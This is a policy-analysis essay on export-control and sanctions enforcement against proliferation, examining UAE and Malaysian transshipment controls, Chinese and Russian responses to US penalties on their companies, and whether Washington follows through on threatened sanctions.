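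Russia outlasted the ban on NASA purchases because NASA came to need the Soyuz more than Russia needed NASA's money. In November 2005 Congress let NASA buy space station services from Russia until 2012, even though no president had certified that Russia met the law's conditions. In September 2008, the month after Russia's war with Georgia, Congress extended the exemption to July 2016.

### Why enforcement lagged behind the promises

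China and Russia made most of these promises when they wanted something specific from Washington. Once they had it, they had less reason to keep the promises. New missile transfers to Pakistan, or reports of them, followed China's pledges of 1992, 1998 and 2000 within about nine months.

Bad faith only partly explains why governments break their promises. A foreign minister can make a promise quickly, but keeping it may take years because the government has to hire inspectors and overrule politically connected exporters. The Chinese military and arms industry, for instance, saw the end of the cruise missile sales to Iran as a surrender to American demands.

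Governments seem to have kept narrow promises better than broad ones. Russia's deal over the Indian engines concerned one contract with one buyer, and Washington could see whether India received the technology. A promise to control all missile-related exports involved far more companies and products and left more room to argue about definitions.

Washington also gave up much of its leverage early. In 1992 it lifted the sanctions in the same month China's letter arrived. It could instead have released the satellites a few at a time, as long as no missiles reached Pakistan. NASA's payments to Russia were closer to this, since they were spread over several years, and during that time Russia kept to the deal over the Indian engines. But NASA was still paying when Russian organizations began helping Iran.

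## Did penalties on transit states work? The United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and later cases

China and Russia often valued the customers their companies were arming. A transit state usually cares much less about any one sale, because it makes its money by moving other countries' goods. A trader in a Gulf port who forwards $1 million of American electronics to Iran may keep a few percent, and the port earns a handling fee. The same port may handle billions of dollars of ordinary goods a year, and that business depends on foreign suppliers and governments trusting the port.

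Damage to the port's standing can therefore cost more than the forbidden trade is worth. Take Calder, an invented trading hub that earns $600 million a year from ordinary re-exports and $6 million from goods diverted to weapons programs. Washington threatens to label Calder a diversion risk, which would cost it a tenth of its ordinary trade, or $60 million a year. Policing the port would cost $16 million, made up of $10 million for inspectors and $6 million in lost diversion trade. By the condition for home governments, Calder will police its port if it puts the chance of the label above about 27 percent ($16 million divided by $60 million).

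But inspections also delay honest shippers, and some of them will move to another port. If Calder loses 5 percent of its ordinary trade this way, policing costs another $30 million and the threshold rises to about 77 percent. Calder would do much better to pass a strict law, hope it satisfies Washington, and inspect very little.

### The threat to the United Arab Emirates

Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, opened a free zone at its Jebel Ali port in 1985. Foreigners could own companies there outright and pay no duty on goods they meant to re-export. More than 300 Iranian companies had operated in the zone by 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*. The UAE was both the home state and the transit state for front companies registered in Dubai.

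American goods were a large part of the problem. In 2007 GAO reported that the United States had become the UAE's largest source of imports, and that the UAE re-exported a larger share of its American imports than other countries did. Commerce Department officials checked where goods shipped to the UAE had ended up, and a high proportion of those checks had unfavorable results.

The United States first targeted companies. In June 2006 it required licenses for exports to Mayrow General Trading and related firms in the UAE, which it linked to electronics usable in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some months later Christopher Padilla, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, complained of the UAE's "alarming lack of oversight". ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE* reports that Padilla warned of unspecified US action if the UAE did not adopt and implement export controls within months.

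The formal threat came on February 26, 2007, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) proposed a new category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Exporters might need more licenses to ship to a listed country, and officials might review applications more strictly, take longer and refuse more of them. The criteria included a large transit trade, inadequate controls and a government unwilling or unable to help stop shipments. They also included a government "not directly involved in diversion activities", so the category covered negligent hubs, not states that ran the smuggling themselves.

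The proposal named no country, but it was widely understood to mean the UAE. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2009) says the label would have greatly embarrassed a government trying to build the country's reputation as a reliable trading hub.

The UAE responded within two weeks. On March 12 its economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said she was "very confident" that a new export control law would keep the UAE out of the group. The UAE had drafted the law with the Commerce Department's help (Inside Trade, *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S*, 2007), and the cabinet approved the draft that month. By March 20, Padilla had told US officials that the UAE would not be in the group, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (Burns, 2007).

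Washington thus lifted the threat more than five months before the UAE had a law. The president of the UAE issued the law on August 31, according to the state news agency's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (WAM, 2007). The United States never created the new category. In June the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) proposed instead to strengthen measures against companies by widening the Entity List, partly because this would avoid new license requirements on whole countries. The change took effect in August 2008 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

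The threat may not be the only reason the UAE adopted export controls. Aaron Dunne, a former head of counterproliferation policy at British customs, gives the fullest account of those controls in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2012). He writes that most observers see the proposal as the "tipping point." But the UAE had told the UN in December 2004 that it expected to finish a draft export law soon, and it set up a committee on export controls shortly before the proposal appeared. The Security Council had also banned nuclear and missile-related supplies to Iran in December 2006.

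The threat probably sped up a law that was already under way. It may also have made the law worse, since the UAE amended it in 14 places within about a year, which Dunne takes as a sign of haste. The part on weapons-related goods followed Singapore's law, according to an October 2007 American cable published by Scoop. The UAE saw Singapore as another trading hub with a similar economy.

### A law without a published control list

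An export control law normally needs a list of the goods that require a license and an office to issue them. The UAE's law referred to an attached table of strategic goods, but no table was attached. The committee in charge first met in May 2009. According to a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009), the UAE had no implementing regulations or licensing authority by that summer, and its new enforcement office expected to start with about 20 staff. In March 2012, four and a half years after the law took effect, Dunne found that the UAE still hadn't published a control list or adopted the regulations.

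Prosecutors had trouble too. A court dismissed one case over zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors, after the judge pointed out that the rules covered zirconium rods, while the goods were a pipe. The official who led the UAE's side in the talks told the Americans that confused expert witnesses may have misled the court, and that the case was still on appeal.

The UAE did stop some shipments. The Wisconsin Project lists 2008 seizures of aluminum tubes from Malaysia, titanium sheets bound for Iran from China, and Chinese aluminum sheets suitable for ballistic missiles. In July 2009 the UAE seized North Korean weapons bound for Iran. American intelligence led to at least one of these seizures, so the record partly reflects what the United States knew and was willing to share.

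Claims that the UAE closed companies under its new export law need more care. The Stimson Center says the UAE shut down 40 companies soon after passing the law. In June 2010 newspapers again reported that it had closed more than 40 companies, this time over dual-use goods and money laundering. Dunne found that the 2010 reports were really about 41 bank accounts, which the authorities had closed under money-laundering and terrorist-finance laws after new UN sanctions on Iran. The UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing* still credits the export law with dozens of closures.

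Dunne thinks the gaps in the law did not prevent the UAE from enforcing UN sanctions, because it had other powers, such as canceling a trader's visa or withdrawing a company's license to operate. But the authorities can use these powers only against traders they already suspect. Exporters still need a published list to know what requires an export license, and without one, dishonest traders can more easily claim ignorance.

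Some American complaints also went beyond UN rules. In 2006 the United States pressed the UAE to search a container bound for Iran that US officials thought held American aluminum sheeting, which wasn't on any international control list. The UAE refused because the container was only passing through, and suggested that the United States intercept the ship or get a UN resolution banning such goods. The UAE normally sent back goods shipped directly from the United States in breach of American rules, but let American goods continue if they had come through a third country. Dunne notes that several large EU states did much the same.

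Reluctance also played a part. Iran took 17 percent of the UAE's re-exports in 2010 and was a stronger military power less than 30 miles away. The UAE also didn't want to appear to be carrying out American policy. The Stimson Center adds that stricter inspections might have sent business to other ports, which is Calder's problem.

Dunne credits most of the later progress to the UAE's 2008 decision to build nuclear power plants, rather than to the threat. The UAE needed foreign technology for the plants, so it had to convince suppliers that nothing would leak to Iran. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in January 2009, but some members of Congress wanted to hold it back until the UAE had dealt with the smuggling. This gave the UAE a continuing reason to improve its controls, whereas the threat of February 2007 had gone by mid-March.

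### Diversion after the law

Smuggling through the UAE continued after the law. From December 2007 to November 2008, one man made at least seven shipments to Iran, through a free zone in the UAE, of vacuum pump equipment that could be used to enrich uranium. Another network obtained more than 105,000 parts between October 2007 and June 2011 and passed them to Iran through a company in Dubai. These cases come from American investigations, so they can't show whether diversion rose or fell after the law, but diversion remained easy enough to attract new smugglers. *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, a June 2010 report for Congress (Katzman, 2010), still described "relatively lax controls" on sensitive technology.

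The rules eventually became much stricter. The UAE passed another law in 2021, *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. It now requires permission to import or export anything on the four main international control lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*. This applies in the free zones too. Controlling imports is unusual, and Dunne explains that it suits a hub because officials learn that a sensitive item has arrived before anyone can send it on.

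Front companies still use the UAE despite stricter rules. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, report that in 2024 Washington added 14 parties outside Iran to the Entity List for supplying Iran, five of them in the UAE. The pattern is similar for Russia. Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, counted 976 companies that the United States sanctioned between February 2022 and January 2025 for helping Russia evade sanctions. The UAE had 125 of them, second only to China's 283. New firms replaced the ones Washington listed, and Timofeev, a political scientist in Moscow, found that 60 percent of the 976 had no website, which suggests that they were set up to evade sanctions.

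Even so, in July 2026 the United States removed the UAE from two country groups, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missile technology, and added it to a favored group that can receive more goods without individual licenses (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026)). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to effective export controls, along with its defense partnership with the United States, its help during a recent American military operation, and close business ties (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

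Better trade status is a sensible reward for a transit hub that polices its ports. But if a country can earn it partly through military cooperation, other hubs may conclude that inspections matter less than helping Washington in other ways.

### The procedure Congress created in 2010

Congress revived the idea of a diversion label in July 2010, in a larger law on Iran sanctions. The President "shall designate" a country under the U.S. Code's *Destinations of Diversion Concern* after making the required determination. According to the Congressional Research Service, the label covers countries that allow substantial diversion to Iran of goods useful for its weapons programs, among others. The Director of National Intelligence must also update a report on diversion at least once a year.

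The penalty is severe. Exporters need a license to send the goods in question to a designated country, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. But the conditions for relief are fairly clear. The President can waive the penalty for 12 months at a time by certifying that the country is taking steps to stop diversion, and the designation ends once the country has adequately strengthened its controls.

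By February 2022 no president had designated a country, and Caves and Lincy found that this was still true three years later. The word "shall" did not require any president to act, because the duty begins only when the President makes the determination. The intelligence report can also be secret, so the public may never learn which countries it describes.

An unused penalty can still work as a threat. The Congressional Research Service says some countries, such as the UAE, have adopted or enforced laws "apparently to avoid designation". The threat can't explain the UAE's 2007 law, which came three years before the statute, although it may have helped with enforcement later. But after 15 years without a designation, a transit state could reasonably put the chance of one close to zero.

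Caves and Lincy think the penalty is impractical for a large trading partner, especially China. Most American dual-use exports to China have legitimate civilian uses, and the presumption of refusal would apply equally to a customer with a long, clean record and a one-person company that opened at a shared address last month. The law also does not cover many of the components Iran uses in its drones, because they are too simple to appear on the control lists.

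Their alternative is to apply the label to the country but vary the restrictions by company. Firms less than about two years old, sole proprietorships and firms sharing an address with several others would face strict licensing. Established companies would face lighter rules because they have more to lose from a listing. This would make it harder for a smuggler to replace a listed company with a new one, but it would also burden honest start-ups, and smugglers might respond by buying old companies.

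### Malaysia's seven-year delay

Malaysia was also a home state in its best-known case. In 2002 and 2003 a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made four shipments of centrifuge parts to a trading company in Dubai. The parts were for the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 authorities seized five containers of them on their way to Libya. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, had arranged the trade.

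The sale involved a factory in Malaysia and a trading hub in Dubai, and either government might have stopped it. Malaysia could have inspected the factory, but Dubai's officials saw only boxes of metal parts arriving from one company and leaving for another.

Malaysia did not pass its main export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, until 2010, about seven years after the seizure. Resolution 1540 had required such controls since April 2004, so the legal duty alone did not produce a quick response. The American proposal of February 2007 did not produce one either. Malaysia could also have worried about that proposal, because it named no country and US officials told GAO that year that Malaysia was a common transshipment point for goods bound for Iran.

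The UAE had a law six months after that proposal, while Malaysia took about three years. One likely reason is that Padilla had publicly singled out the UAE, so it had good reason to expect to be first on the list. Washington then dropped the plan before other hubs had much reason to worry. The UAE also had a draft ready, whereas a hub starting from nothing would have needed longer even if it had taken the threat as seriously.

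Malaysia's act and the American statute on diversion came in the same year, which is only weak evidence that one caused the other. The UAE's law took almost three years from the first report of a draft, and Malaysia had probably begun work on its own before Congress passed the statute. The exposure of the Khan network had embarrassed Malaysia, which also makes and exports advanced goods and so had its own interest in keeping the trust of foreign suppliers.

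The new law did not solve the problem. In 2025 Caves and Lincy named Malaysia among the hubs where small trading firms dissolve after a listing and reopen under new names. Malaysia is also one of the five countries for which Washington began requiring licenses for advanced chips in 2026.

### Two tests from the sanctions on Russia

In 2023 the European Union gave itself a similar power over countries that help Russia evade EU sanctions. It can ban exports of selected dual-use goods and technologies to a country that has persistently failed to stop their diversion to Russia. This power is easier to use than the American version because the EU can target a few products without restricting other trade. The EU had not used it by February 2025 but did so later.

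A threat against banks seems to have quickly reduced the same kind of trade through Turkey and Hong Kong, neither of which had received a diversion label. In December 2023 the United States authorized sanctions on any foreign bank that helped Russia obtain 29 categories of goods. In the first quarter of 2024 Turkey's exports of the most important military-related goods to Russia reportedly fell by 40 percent. Shipments through Hong Kong fell by 28 percent over a similar period.

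Caves and Lincy attribute these declines to the bank sanctions but expect evaders to find ways around them over time. The EU's unused power may have worried Turkey as well, so the banks may not account for the whole decline there. Still, the banks could refuse a payment the next day, without waiting for a government to write regulations or train inspectors.

The second test concerns India, a buyer of oil rather than a transit state. Some weeks after imposing the extra tariff on Indian goods in August 2025, the United States sanctioned the large Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil. The tariff could work only if the Indian government persuaded the country's refiners to stop buying Russian oil. The sanctions gave refiners and their banks a reason to stop regardless of what the government wanted.

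The timing makes it hard to tell whether the tariff or the sanctions reduced imports more. Suppose a cargo arrives two months after a refiner orders it. If the tariff led refiners to order less in September, imports would first fall in November, when the sanctions could also be reducing them. Refiners might also hurry to take deliveries before the sanctions took full effect, which would raise imports for a month and make the later drop look larger than it was.

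Prices, trade talks and unlisted traders also complicate the comparison. If Russia offered a bigger discount to keep its customers, imports could recover with both measures still in place. India was also negotiating with Washington over trade in general, and might have cut its purchases to get a better deal on something else. Refiners could replace oil from Rosneft or Lukoil with Russian oil from an unlisted trader, so a fall in purchases from those two companies would not necessarily mean that India was buying less Russian oil.

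## How home governments respond: policing, protecting, sacrificing one company or retaliating

After Washington sanctions a company, its home government can police it, protect it, let it take the penalty so that other companies avoid one, or retaliate. China has done all four, because it values some companies and some trades much more than others.

### Policing

Policing a listed company is worthwhile for a home government when the company is minor and embarrassing. Suppose Washington lists a trading firm in Belmark that has a dozen employees and sells $1 million of missile parts a year. If Belmark closes the firm, it loses a little tax revenue and can tell Washington that it has acted. It still has no reason to police the missile trade as a whole, which it values at $150 million, so it leaves the other firms alone.

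China's treatment of sanctioned oil tankers looks similar. In 2025 Washington sanctioned more than 180 ships in the shadow fleet, the aging tankers with hidden owners that carry Russian and Iranian oil. Ayres and Tsering report that Shandong Port Group, a Chinese state-owned company, then banned sanctioned ships from the port that serves many of the buyers. The ban applied only to those ships, and the oil trade stayed legal. Tankers that Washington hadn't sanctioned soon joined the fleet, and Chinese imports of Russian oil recovered within months.

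The port company may also have been protecting itself from sanctions, without any order from Beijing. In August 2025, shortly before President Putin visited Beijing, a tanker carrying gas from a sanctioned Russian plant docked at a Chinese terminal for the first time. So the authorities seem to enforce such bans only when it suits them. Their commitment to enforcement is also in doubt in the case of Dandong Hongxiang, the trading company accused of helping a North Korean bank, because the outcome of the Chinese police investigation is unclear.

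### Protecting

A government protects a listed company when it needs what the company makes. Suppose sanctions cost Belmark's missile maker $60 million a year because it has to buy worse parts at higher prices. If the company closed, the defense ministry would pay $200 million a year more for imported missiles, so Belmark will cover the $60 million.

*The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) models this choice. In the model, sanctions cut a company off from foreign inputs and raise its costs. If the government values the company's goods highly enough, it would rather nationalize the company than let it close. The government then takes the company's profits but also absorbs its losses, including those from sanctions. Companies the government needs less bear the losses on their private sales themselves.

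They tested this on the American and European sanctions on Russia that began in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Ahn (2022), presenting the same study, describes a sample of 80,902 companies in 77 countries, about three-quarters of them in Russia. The sample included 545 companies that were sanctioned or linked to sanctioned people, and 2,392 of their subsidiaries. The rest were unsanctioned companies in the same countries and industries.

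The researchers compared how each group's accounts changed between 2012 and 2016. They needed a comparison because the price of oil collapsed in late 2014, which hurt Russian companies whether or not they were sanctioned. If a sanctioned oil company's revenue fell by 40 percent and its unsanctioned competitors' by 15 percent, the method would attribute only the difference, 25 percentage points, to the sanctions.

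Compared with their peers, sanctioned companies lost on average about a quarter of their revenue, over half of their asset value and about a third of their employees. Companies in which a sanctioned firm held only a minority stake were not under sanctions, but they lost about as much as its majority-owned subsidiaries. This fits the claim that banks and customers drop anyone who looks risky. Losses were much larger in industries that depended on Western services such as finance and technology.

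These losses are measured relative to competitors, so they can overstate or understate the damage. They overstate it if customers moved from sanctioned companies to competitors, which then grew, and understate it if customers avoided the whole industry or state banks lent to sanctioned companies at their competitors' expense.

To test whether the Russian state protected sanctioned companies, Ahn and Ludema used official lists of companies important to defense, employment or the banking system. Of the 374 listed companies, 40 were under sanctions. Being listed offset all of the estimated loss of revenue and about half of the loss of assets and jobs. There were also many reports of the state helping sanctioned companies with contracts, loan guarantees, new capital and tax breaks.

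This is good but indirect evidence of protection, because the study infers the help from how the companies performed. Also, only 40 companies were both strategic and sanctioned. Ahn and Ludema say Russia had named these companies as strategic before the sanctions. But Ahn dates two of the lists, and the latest version of the third, to early 2015, so Russia may have added some companies because they were already under sanctions.

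Ahn put the sanctions' cost to Russia at roughly $95 billion, or 4.2 percent of its 2013 economic output, but called this a naive extrapolation. Protecting the strategic companies added about $77 billion, bringing the total to 7.5 percent. Listing a company can therefore cost its government a lot even when the company looks unharmed, which is why Ahn recommends listing strategic companies. But the government can pass the cost on to taxpayers, and Ahn doesn't test whether bearing it changes a government's policy.

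Protection probably weakens deterrence most for companies that make complete missiles, because governments most want to keep those companies. But protecting a small supplier would cost far less than protecting Russia's largest banks and arms makers.

### Sacrificing one company

A bank that has already lost its American accounts risks little by taking on more forbidden business, so its government can let that bank handle all of it. Suppose Belmark has ten large banks that each earn $100 million a year from dollar business, and all of them handle payments for the missile trade. Washington could threaten $1 billion a year of their income. If Belmark moves the payments to one small bank that earns $5 million a year from dollar business, Washington can threaten only that $5 million, unless it holds the other banks responsible too.

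Ayres and Tsering think China has "cordoned off" parts of its banking system for business with Iran. The best-known example is the Bank of Kunlun, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2012 over its dealings with Iran. Foreign sanctions experts have since documented its role in payments for Iranian oil. The cordoned-off parts also include provincial banks with few ties to the dollar. China's large banks generally comply with American sanctions when they face a credible threat.

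Beijing may not have needed to plan this shift in payments. Banks with valuable dollar business had their own reasons to stop handling the payments, which would then have moved to banks with less to lose. But Beijing could have closed the remaining channel, and it didn't.

Chinese oil refining has developed in a similar way. China takes about 90 percent of Iran's crude exports. Its buyers include small independent refineries known as teapots, many of them in Shandong Province. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quotes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission as saying that China uses "smaller purchases and shell companies" to avoid the appearance of sanctionable deals. In April 2025 the United States sanctioned two teapots, but the others could keep buying.

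China gains a lot from tolerating the trade because sanctions make the oil cheap. Ayres and Tsering put the discount at $10 to $30 a barrel and cite an estimate that China imported 1.6 million barrels a day from Iran in July 2025. At that rate, the discount would total $5.8 billion to $17.5 billion a year, though some of that compensates for risk and pays middlemen.

The separation between large and small companies isn't complete. Iranian money exchangers have controlled accounts at large Chinese banks, though it isn't clear how much the banks knew. Sinosure, a state insurer under China's finance ministry, underwrote many of the contracts in an arrangement that used payments for Iranian oil to fund Chinese construction in Iran. About $8.4 billion moved through this arrangement in 2024. If Washington were willing to sanction institutions as large as these, sacrificing one small bank would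 protect much less.

Small companies sometimes cut back too. After the January 2025 sanctions on Russian oil, Chinese state companies bought less, while the small independent refineries known as teapots kept buying, and some bought more. When the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil that October, state companies suspended seaborne purchases of Russian oil, and early reports suggested that teapots were also buying less. But many refineries had nearly used up their import quotas for the year, so fear of sanctions may explain only part of the drop.

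### Retaliating

Retaliation benefits a home government when it makes the enforcing state more reluctant to list another company, or when it pleases voters or officials at home and does the country little harm. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* describes several laws China has adopted for retaliation.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 covers people and organizations that China holds responsible for foreign restrictions on it. China can freeze their assets, bar them from entering the country and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them, much as the United States does with blocking sanctions. The Unreliable Entity List, created in 2020, covers companies that China says have harmed its sovereignty, security or development. Listed companies can lose the right to trade with China or invest there.

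China listed two parties under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. It suspended the measures against five of them after the late-2025 trade truce. It put two companies on the Unreliable Entity List in 2023, three in 2024 and 76 in 2025. China added 116 names to the two lists combined in 2024 and 115 in 2025, so it seems to have shifted from one list to the other more than it increased its overall use of them. It also added 82 names in 2025 to a third list, which restricts exports of dual-use goods to named buyers.

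China has mostly used both main lists against defense companies, often for selling arms to Taiwan, so these figures aren't a count of responses to American listings. On December 26, 2025, China sanctioned 20 American companies after Washington approved large arms sales to the island.

WilmerHale expects the sanctions to have little practical effect because most of these companies can't do business with China anyway. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, called being sanctioned a "Christmas gift". Washington has the same problem with Birch Trading, which sells nothing in the United States. China could do more harm by listing parent companies that also make civilian products, but it has generally avoided this because it needs the products. In the December round, it listed "Boeing in St. Louis", where the company builds military aircraft, rather than all of Boeing.

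China's dispute with the European Union is a more direct example of a government retaliating for sanctions on its companies. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned two small Chinese banks, which it accused of providing cryptocurrency services that supported Russia's war. The next month China sanctioned two small Lithuanian banks that had no business in China. Chinese banks still behaved much as the EU wanted. Ayres and Tsering report that one of the two Chinese banks, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank, stopped accepting payments from Russia, and that other Chinese banks paused business with it.

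The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. Companies can ask for permission to comply if defying the sanctions would seriously harm them. In 2018 the EU extended the statute to the reimposed American sanctions on Iran.

Many companies left Iran regardless. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) lists Renault's and Citroën's investments in a joint venture, a Scania bus factory and a Siemens technology agreement among the projects that ended. Ruys and Ryngaert think fear of American sanctions was the likely reason, and call the effectiveness of blocking statutes and similar measures "uncertain". A company can also say it left because Iran was a bad place to do business, which a European regulator would find hard to disprove.

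### The dispute over jurisdiction

European governments also have a legal objection to secondary sanctions. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals abroad. Suppose a company in state A sells machinery to state C. A's law allows the sale, and state B has no territorial or national link to it. If B penalizes the company, it punishes conduct that was lawful where it took place and interferes with A's right to decide whom its companies trade with.

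The United States often claims a link, but Ruys and Ryngaert consider many of these, such as a contract priced in dollars or the re-export of American technology, "rather tenuous". Beaucillon's *'Secondary Sanctions'* gives further examples. Washington has treated foreign companies that Americans control as if they were American. It has also argued that foreign companies profiting from property Cuba seized after its revolution have a "substantial effect" on the United States.

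Treaties may strengthen the legal case against secondary sanctions. World Trade Organization rules limit import and export bans and require members to treat one another equally, and many countries also have trade or investment treaties with the United States. Ruys and Ryngaert conclude that the legality of at least some secondary sanctions is "doubtful".

The EU says it applies its own sanctions only where there is a link to its territory, nationals or companies, or to business done in the EU. To extend their reach, it asks other governments to adopt the same measures. UN sanctions reach further because every member state has agreed to be bound by the Security Council's decisions.

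The United States replies that a state may choose whom it admits to its own market. On this view, the company in state A is free to keep selling to C, but it can't expect to keep American customers and bank accounts as well. China applies the same principle in its Unreliable Entity List, which excludes American companies from Chinese trade over sales to Taiwan that are lawful in the United States. A treaty claim against such sanctions is also hard to win, because trade treaties contain exceptions for national security.

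This reply works best for measures such as the INKSNA penalties, which mostly withhold American contracts, aid and exports. Ruys and Ryngaert analyze restrictions on market access separately from sanctions that go further. A fine or a criminal charge is harder to defend this way because it punishes past conduct and doesn't just refuse future business. The United States went this far when it fined BNP Paribas and when it asked Canada to arrest Meng Wanzhou.

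The home state's objection is also weaker when the goods are for a weapons program. Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports of weapons-related materials, so a government can't easily defend a sale by saying it never passed the necessary law. The objection is stronger when the goods aren't on any international control list, as with the aluminum sheeting that the UAE refused to seize in 2006.

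The legal arguments have had little effect on how these disputes ended. In 1982 the American company Dresser and its French subsidiary went to a US court to challenge the restrictions on the Soviet gas pipeline, and lost. The US government lifted the restrictions later that year, after several European companies defied them.

### Do company measures let governments stay passive?

A common criticism of measures against companies is that they let the home government do nothing. In her 2021 testimony to the commission, Lincy called China's response to its private suppliers "(at best) passive" because it neither prevented nor punished their exports. When the United States prosecuted Chinese nationals, Chinese officials reportedly objected.

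Beijing has been slow to control some state companies too. Wuhan Sanjiang, the exporter that supplied Pakistan's missile program, sold North Korea six heavy trucks in 2011, supposedly for carrying lumber. North Korea turned them into missile launchers. The United States sanctioned the company in 2017 for selling Iran more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors, and again in 2020 for supporting Iran's missile program.

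The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* refer to China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American export controls and sanctions, and include a recommendation that Congress consider combining the offices that enforce them into one agency. Some evidence from the commission's staff suggests that the Chinese government takes an active part in the evasion. Ayres and Tsering note that Chinese customs data show no oil imports from Iran, while reported imports from transshipment hubs such as Malaysia have grown. They believe China knowingly misreports where the oil comes from.

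On this evidence, years of U.S. penalties on Chinese companies didn't make Beijing police its exporters. We can't conclude that the penalties caused Beijing's inaction, because it might have done just as little without them. The bargains of the 1990s suggest that Beijing promises more when the government itself has something to lose, but it didn't keep all of those promises.

The threat to Chinese banks also seems to influence the government. Russia has repeatedly asked China to connect the two countries' payment messaging systems, and Ayres and Tsering say Beijing has refused because of the risk of secondary sanctions. In August 2024, after American threats, so many Chinese banks canceled or paused Russian payments that trade dropped sharply for three weeks. So Beijing limits its help when large banks are at risk, but listing a small trader in missile parts does not put them at risk.

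Lincy accepts that most Chinese suppliers have no American business to lose, but still recommends listing them. Whatever Beijing does, a listing warns American manufacturers about selling to the company, can hurt its operations in third countries, and gives other governments information they can use to stop shipments.

They do depend on Washington, which has also been slow to act. Between March 2018 and June 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea recommended sanctions on 25 companies and people and 31 ships. According to Lincy, the United States had sanctioned only three of the 25 and two of the 31 ships, all before the Panel recommended it.

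## Does the enforcing government follow through?

A supplier considering a forbidden sale has to guess whether Washington will actually impose a penalty. In theory, threats to penalize companies are more believable than threats to penalize countries because carrying them out does less harm to the enforcing state. Putting a small trading firm on a sanctions list does the United States almost no harm, while a tariff on the firm's country raises prices for Americans and may start a trade dispute.

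The number of penalties supports this claim. The Bush administration sanctioned Chinese parties over weapons-related transfers on 20 occasions, according to a Congressional Research Service summary posted online by the University of Southern California. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, counts another 18 under President Obama. During the Bush years, Washington also relied on China to press North Korea to disarm and supported China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington could evidently penalize Chinese companies and still work with their government. By contrast, no president had used the 2010 diversion label against any country by 2025.

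But 38 occasions in 14 years is not many, given that Salisbury and Jones cite an official estimate that about 90 percent of the goods for the Iranian and North Korean weapons programs pass through China. Most of the penalized companies also mattered little to the American economy. Penalizing a company that American businesses would miss is a harder test of whether the government follows through.

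### Findings that officials avoided

In the 1990s, American manufacturers used China's state rocket companies to launch satellites. US missile sanctions law required a penalty once the government determined that a company had made a forbidden sale, unless the President waived it. Officials who opposed the penalty therefore had a reason to avoid the determination. President Clinton admitted in April 1998 that such laws tempted the executive branch to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". Senator Jesse Helms, who wrote the missile sanctions law, quoted the remark at a June hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998).

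Helms showed the committee two versions of a 1995 arms control report. In the version other agencies had approved, the government was concerned about a possible transfer of M-11 missiles to Pakistan and was "urgently seeking clarification". After White House edits, the report mentioned only "M-11 related transfers", which the government was monitoring. Washington had already penalized China over missile technology. The wording mattered because a finding that China had sent complete missiles would have required heavier sanctions, ending American manufacturers' licenses to launch satellites there.

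Gary Milhollin, the head of the Wisconsin Project, testified that by autumn 1996 intelligence agencies had finished their findings on Chinese missile sales to Pakistan and Iran. Government lawyers had also concluded that an attempted sale was enough for a penalty. The National Security Council was then supposed to collect the agencies' opinions and send them to the State Department for a decision. He said that never happened, and that the case was still open more than a year and a half later.

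A generous reading of the evidence could have the same effect. The 1992 law on arms for Iran and Iraq covered transfers of conventional weapons only if they were destabilizing. The Clinton administration said China's anti-ship missiles threatened American forces in the Gulf, but decided that Iran had not received a destabilizing number or type.

The administration also found a way to impose sanctions without losing the satellite launches. The lighter missile sanctions barred exports of "missile-related" items, and satellites contain some of these, such as gyroscopes. The State Department held that a gyroscope inside a satellite was still missile-related, while the Commerce Department treated it as part of the satellite. Between 1996 and 1998 the administration moved satellite licensing from State to Commerce, so a Chinese company under the lighter sanctions could keep its launch business.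 Milhollin thought this removed most of the deterrent, since launches were among the most valuable contracts these companies could get from the United States. The sanctions of September 2001 ended this protection by cutting off satellite exports again.

Much of this account comes from the administration's critics, and Helms was a Republican attacking a Democratic president. But Clinton's remark supports their main complaint.

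The administration also had reasonable arguments for discretion. In *Statement on Returning Without Approval to the House of Representatives Legislation*, Clinton warned that sanctions over missile sales could damage work with Russia on arms control and law enforcement. Stuart Eizenstat, a senior State Department official, told lawmakers that the power to waive sanctions had made the laws on investment in Cuba and Iran more effective. He thought the automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests had harmed American interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*.

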